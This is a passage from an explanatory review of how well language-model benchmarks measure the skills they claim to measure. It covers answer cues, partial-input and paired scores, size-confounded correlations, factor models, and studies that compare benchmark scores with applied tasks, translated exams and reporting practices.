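They accept that balancing can still remove some cues and help models generalise. Their argument is also mainly about training data. A test set isn't used for training, so its makers can cancel out a particular cue without losing the information that determines the answer, as Niven and Kao did with their mirrored arguments. Eisenstein's causal definition, published at about the same time, suggests cancelling out cues that could change without changing the correct answer.

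How the makers remove a cue also matters. Ovcharov contrasts the filtered judges' exam with work by Watson and colleagues on employment tribunal cases, where some of the text revealed the outcome. Watson's team removed that information from every case, and the system's score hardly fell, which suggests that the cases also contained a real signal. Filtering drops whole items instead, so the cue remains in any item the filter missed.

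Training models less on each benchmark does help. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, it scored 23% when prompted without training and 41% after training. But strong models no longer need such training to use clues in the options. Ovcharov found no sign that GPT-5.6 had memorised the judges' exam, yet it still answered half of the filtered questions.

### What to report beside a score

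No repair removes every fault, so readers need other numbers alongside the score to interpret it. The table gives an invented example for a system tested on 1,000 four-option questions.

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% |
| Best no-skill baseline (always "B") | 27% |
| Partial-input score (options only) | 45% |
| Paired score (original and edited version both right) | 70% |
| Known key errors (in a random sample of 300) | 3% |

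The system scores 57 points above the no-skill baseline, but a system that never saw the questions could get 18 of those points. If the system were 84% accurate on both versions and its errors were unrelated, it would get both versions right about 71% of the time. The paired score is close to that, so it gives no sign of a shortcut that the edits would expose. Wrong answer keys limit a perfect system to about 97%, so they can explain only a small part of this system's 16% error rate. The estimate of key errors comes from a sample of only 300, though, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

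Each figure needs a note on how the tester got it. If a small prompted model scores 45% on partial inputs, a stronger or trained model could score much higher, so the note should name the model and mention any training. For the paired score, the note should describe the edits, because the score covers only the shortcuts those edits can expose. If the makers filtered the benchmark, the note should name the models they used, since those models' scores will be too low compared with others. If a language model graded the answers, the note should also give its name and version.

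## Comparing the score with outside evidence

A benchmark can have a correct answer key, balanced labels, new items and no known cues, and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a test called "reading comprehension" contains only questions about what single words in a passage mean. Models that can define words in context will do well on it, but their scores are weak evidence that they can follow an argument over several pages. Checking the items more carefully would not reveal the problem, because each item is sound.

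Evidence that a test measures the intended skill has to come from outside the test. Scores should agree with other measures of the same skill, which psychologists call convergent evidence, and agree less with measures of different skills (discriminant evidence). They should also predict how well systems perform where people actually use the skill (predictive evidence). The social-bias test that Desai and colleagues examined did poorly on such comparisons because its rankings were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other social-bias tests.

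Researchers usually check whether a score agrees with outside evidence by testing many models and calculating correlations. If models that do well on one maths test also do well on another, the two tests may be measuring the same skill. But models differ in more than maths ability, and those other differences can also produce a high correlation.

### How model size creates high correlations

Suppose researchers give two maths tests and a history quiz to 100 language models of very different sizes. Larger models do better on all three, and each score has a correlation of 0.9 with model size, measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters.

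| Pair of tests | Correlation | Correlation with size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Maths A and maths B | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Maths A and history | 0.81 | 0 |
| Maths B and history | 0.81 | 0 |

The correlation of 0.91 between the maths tests is weaker convergent evidence than it looks on its own. The history quiz correlates with both maths tests at 0.81, and in this example its only link to them is that larger models do better on all three. When size is the only link between two tests, their correlation is the product of their correlations with size, here 0.9 × 0.9.

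A partial correlation removes this link. If *r* is the correlation between two tests, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with size, the partial correlation is

(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

For the maths tests this is (0.91 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or 0.53, and for maths and history it is 0. The small gap between 0.91 and 0.81 is the only evidence in the table that the maths tests share something specific to maths.

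Better training data, like larger model size, can raise scores on many kinds of tests, so researchers sometimes also control for scores on unrelated tests. These controls can remove too much. If larger models really are better at maths, holding size constant discards some of the differences in skill that the tests measure. The partial correlation shows only whether models that do well for their size on one maths test also do well for their size on the other.

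### Removing size from the scores of 4,395 models

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) made this kind of comparison with 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard, using their scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks range from detecting sarcasm to logical deduction. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that both involve looking up the properties of listed objects.

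Kearns then fitted a curve that predicts each task's score from model size. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation, depending on the task. After Kearns subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tasks, but models that do well for their size on one task still tend to do well for their size on others. They may have had better training data, or they may be better at answering multiple-choice questions.

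Factor models try to work out how many abilities lie behind a set of scores. A factor is an unobserved quantity inferred from scores that rise and fall together. The model treats each score as a weighted sum of the factors plus an error specific to that test, which absorbs quirks such as a confusing answer format. Principal component analysis, a common alternative, has no such term, so these quirks can end up in the estimated abilities. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" keeps the error term and adds model size as an influence on the abilities. It also relates abilities to scores with an S-shaped curve, because scores level off near chance level and near 100%.

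In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that both the dominant factor and the general ability that Ilić and Gignac had reported in an earlier study of language models were stand-ins for model size.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without model size, and the three largest factors in that version accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference to the split. The main factors in the structured model still correlate with size.

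Kearns also tested prediction, by withholding one task at a time and using the lower 80% of its scores to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. A model's results on other tasks therefore predicted its score better than its size did. But the difference between the structured model and principal components was not significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

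The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. The leaderboard's models share 64 architectures, and many are probably closely related. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models from an earlier version of the leaderboard to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

### Five scores that predict most of the others

Scores for newer and stronger models follow an even simpler pattern. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a published score. They tried to predict the missing scores by describing each model with a few numbers, called factors, and found that two factors worked best.

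The first factor is general ability. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it, and it ranks the models much as their average scores do. The second factor separates benchmarks on coding and long documents from those on web search and competition maths.

From scores on five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), their method predicts a model's published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. This understates the error, because it counts the five known scores as perfect predictions and the researchers chose the five using the same table of scores. A fairer test, which hides half of each model's scores and measures the error only on those, gives a median error of 4.6 points.

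They also predicted scores for 27 models using only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score per model and 4.8 points with five, although these figures again count the known scores as perfect.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation among models with complete scores. This is weaker evidence, because they could find complete scores only for small groups, such as 42 models on four benchmarks or six models on 13. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two factors would explain much of the variation whatever the benchmarks measured. Two factors may also predict best partly because three quarters of the scores are missing, which could make a real third factor too hard to estimate.

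### One skill or many that improve together

Developers often announce a model with scores on 40 or more benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's result means that one general improvement could produce most of the gains, so gains on all 40 are not evidence of 40 separate improvements. If scores on science and general knowledge tests predict a maths score to within a few points, the maths score needs further support before it counts as evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

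However, the result does not show that the benchmarks all measure the same thing. Developers tend to work on coding, maths and knowledge at the same time, so scores on all three would rise together even if the skills were separate. A better test would be to change one skill alone, for example by giving a model extra training in maths, and see which other scores improve.

Predictions that are off by four or five points can also miss differences that matter. The predictions put two models in the right order 92% of the time when their benchmark scores were at least five points apart, and 84% of the time across all pairs with different scores. Someone choosing between two models with similar scores would still need to run the benchmark.

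Zeng and Papailiopoulos still see value in running a predictable benchmark, because the results can show where a model fails or suggest that it has seen the items before. A score far above the prediction would be a good reason to check for contamination, though a real strength in the area tested could also explain it.

### Whether commonsense benchmarks predict applied tasks

A direct way to check a benchmark's value is to test whether its scores predict performance on a different task that requires the same skill. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) does this for four tests of common sense: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Social IQA and Physical IQA. It also includes a revised version of each, such as GoldenSwag for HellaSwag, to see whether repairing a benchmark makes it a better predictor.

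They tested 23 open models from six families on these benchmarks and on eight applied tasks. In False Beliefs, a model must track what a character wrongly believes, and in TRIP, it must follow physical changes through a series of events. Other tasks involve sarcasm, indirect requests and what a speaker implies. As controls, the researchers used tests of grammar, formal maths and logic, and graduate-level science.

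Three of the four revised benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande called WinoWhat, was a worse predictor than the original. Its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. None of the revisions consistently improved prediction, so revising a benchmark can improve its items without making its scores more useful for choosing a model.

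Before any controls were applied, most of the clear positive correlations were with False Beliefs and TRIP. Some correlations with the implied-meaning task were negative. The top three models on a commonsense benchmark and the top three on an applied task typically had only about one model in common.

Gevers and Daelemans then controlled for model size, model family and the other tests. No correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. With only 23 models and so many controls, a partial correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.5 to reach significance even without the correction. The lack of significant correlations therefore doesn't show that the benchmarks measure nothing beyond general ability.

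A second analysis gave a more positive result. The researchers fitted a prediction formula to five model families and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each family. They scored the predictions by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. For accuracy on TRIP, predictions from model size and the control tests alone had an *R*² of 0.04, and adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.45. For False Beliefs, it rose from −0.28 to 0.48. Part of the False Beliefs gain only brought the predictions up to the level of guessing the average. For sarcasm and one of the tasks on emotions and attitudes, *R*² stayed below zero.

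Across all the comparisons, benchmarks correlated less with tasks in their own subject area than with tasks in other areas. If Social IQA measures a distinct social ability, for example, it should show the opposite pattern and be best at predicting the social tasks.

Some of the applied tasks may have had too few items for a fair test. The smallest had 31, so chance alone could easily shift a model's score by nine points, and noise of that size weakens any correlation. But all the tasks used the same multiple-choice scoring as the benchmarks, which could have strengthened the correlation. The models were open ones with at most 72 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for the strongest current systems.

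### Translated tests and local exams

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, used similar methods to ask whether a machine-translated version of MMLU can replace tests written in the target language. They gave 29 models both kinds of test in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They first predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its reading ability in that language, then checked whether adding its translated MMLU score improved the prediction.

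The table shows four of the seven comparisons. Rank agreement is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Local test | Rank agreement with translated MMLU | Extra variation explained | Evidence that MMLU helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8 points | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 points | Robust |
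| Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 0.9 points | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 points | Not significant |

The Danish result shows why rank agreement is not enough. The translated test puts the models in nearly the right order, but it adds almost no information beyond model size and reading ability. The gain for the Estonian exams is also small, because size and reading ability alone explain 95% of the variation.

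Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated benchmark is most useful when its content overlaps with that of the local test. This is plausible, because translating MMLU cannot add questions about Sweden. But the test of Swedish facts was also the only one in which models had to write their own answers, so the format may explain some of the difference.

### From exams to clinical records

These comparisons are all between one test and another, but the most useful evidence would come from a model's performance in the work itself. An exam question for doctors usually describes one case in a paragraph, with most of the irrelevant details removed. A real clinical record can be long and disorganised, and it may not contain the most important fact. A model could be very good at answering exam questions but unreliable with real records.

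Alaa and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that medical benchmarks should prioritise construct validity. Thellmann and colleagues cite the paper as showing that high benchmark scores do not predict real-world performance.

A hospital could check this for a particular exam by running several models on both the exam and a sample of records for which doctors have agreed on the right answers. As with judge models, a high correlation between the two sets of scores would not be enough, because models that score over 90% on the exam could rank in the same order on the records but get only 50% to 60% right.

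A low correlation can mislead too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a relationship is hard to detect when all the scores are similar. If every model scores between 92% and 94% on the exam, most of the differences may be noise. The exam would then be useless for choosing between those models, but it might still distinguish them from a model that scores 50%.

### Starting from a theory or from a claim

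Researchers can check whether a score has the right correlations only if they know which correlations to expect. They disagree about how much theory this requires.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write down the theory before they build the benchmark. A nomological network, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl, is a map of how an ability relates to other abilities and to things people can observe. For a test of reasoning, Freiesleben's method has four steps:

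1. Set out the network. One established theory of human abilities treats reasoning as a combination of tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving logic puzzles. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should go with good working memory but be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and check whether its correlations with other abilities match the network.
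4. If they don't match, revise the benchmarks or the network.

The main argument for comparing a score with outside evidence is that words like "reasoning" create expectations. People who hear that a model reasons well will assume it also has the abilities that accompany reasoning in humans. If it lacks them, the word will mislead people even when the score is accurate.

Freiesleben considers two other theories of validity. Borsboom's causal theory requires that an ability exists and causes the differences in scores. This is hard to show for language models, because researchers have mostly found internal mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick and Kane focus on whether the evidence justifies a given interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben objects that their approach gives researchers little help in working out what a word like "reasoning" means.

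Salaudeen and colleagues start with the claim somebody wants to make and look for the evidence that claim needs. They illustrate this with GPQA, the set of very hard science questions:

- **The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science.** GPQA measures this directly. The evidence needed is that its questions cover the subjects well and that the result holds in other settings.
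- **A higher GPQA score predicts a higher score on a PhD qualifying exam.** This mainly needs data showing that the two scores go together. Nobody has to define reasoning first.
- **The model has a general ability to reason.** This needs convergent and discriminant evidence, and a network that connects reasoning to other abilities.

The two positions differ mostly on where to begin. Salaudeen and colleagues also call an explicit network "vital" for claims about abstract abilities, and they say AI research still lacks one. Someone choosing a model to fill in tax forms can skip the network and test whether the benchmark predicts performance on tax forms, which Freiesleben would require anyway. If someone claims that a model can reason, it seems fair to ask what else should be true if the claim is right.

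However, the correlations expected in a network borrowed from psychology may not hold for language models. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning and emotional intelligence should not correlate. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that nearly all test scores rise together among language models, so two good tests of these abilities would probably still correlate. A researcher who used raw correlations would reject the network or the tests for the wrong reason. The comparison makes more sense after controlling for model size or general ability.

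Kearns is more sceptical about borrowing theories of human abilities at all, because people do not have parameter counts and do not train on data that may include the test. Freiesleben accepts that the right network for language models may differ from the human network, but treats the human one as a starting point that keeps the words close to their ordinary meaning.

### What benchmark papers report

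Most benchmark papers provide much less evidence than either approach calls for. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, all of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the skill it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for the benchmark's validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar skills | 35.2% |
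| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged that 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so about 41% of all the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. The figure for validity evidence is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% included items chosen because they were easy to obtain.

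These percentages depend on judgement, so other reviewers might have reached somewhat different ones. Two reviewers read each paper in a random sample of 46, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was a moderate 0.52. The figure for statistical tests is so low that modest errors would hardly change its meaning. In most of the papers, readers could not tell from the reported results whether one model's lead over another was larger than chance would produce.
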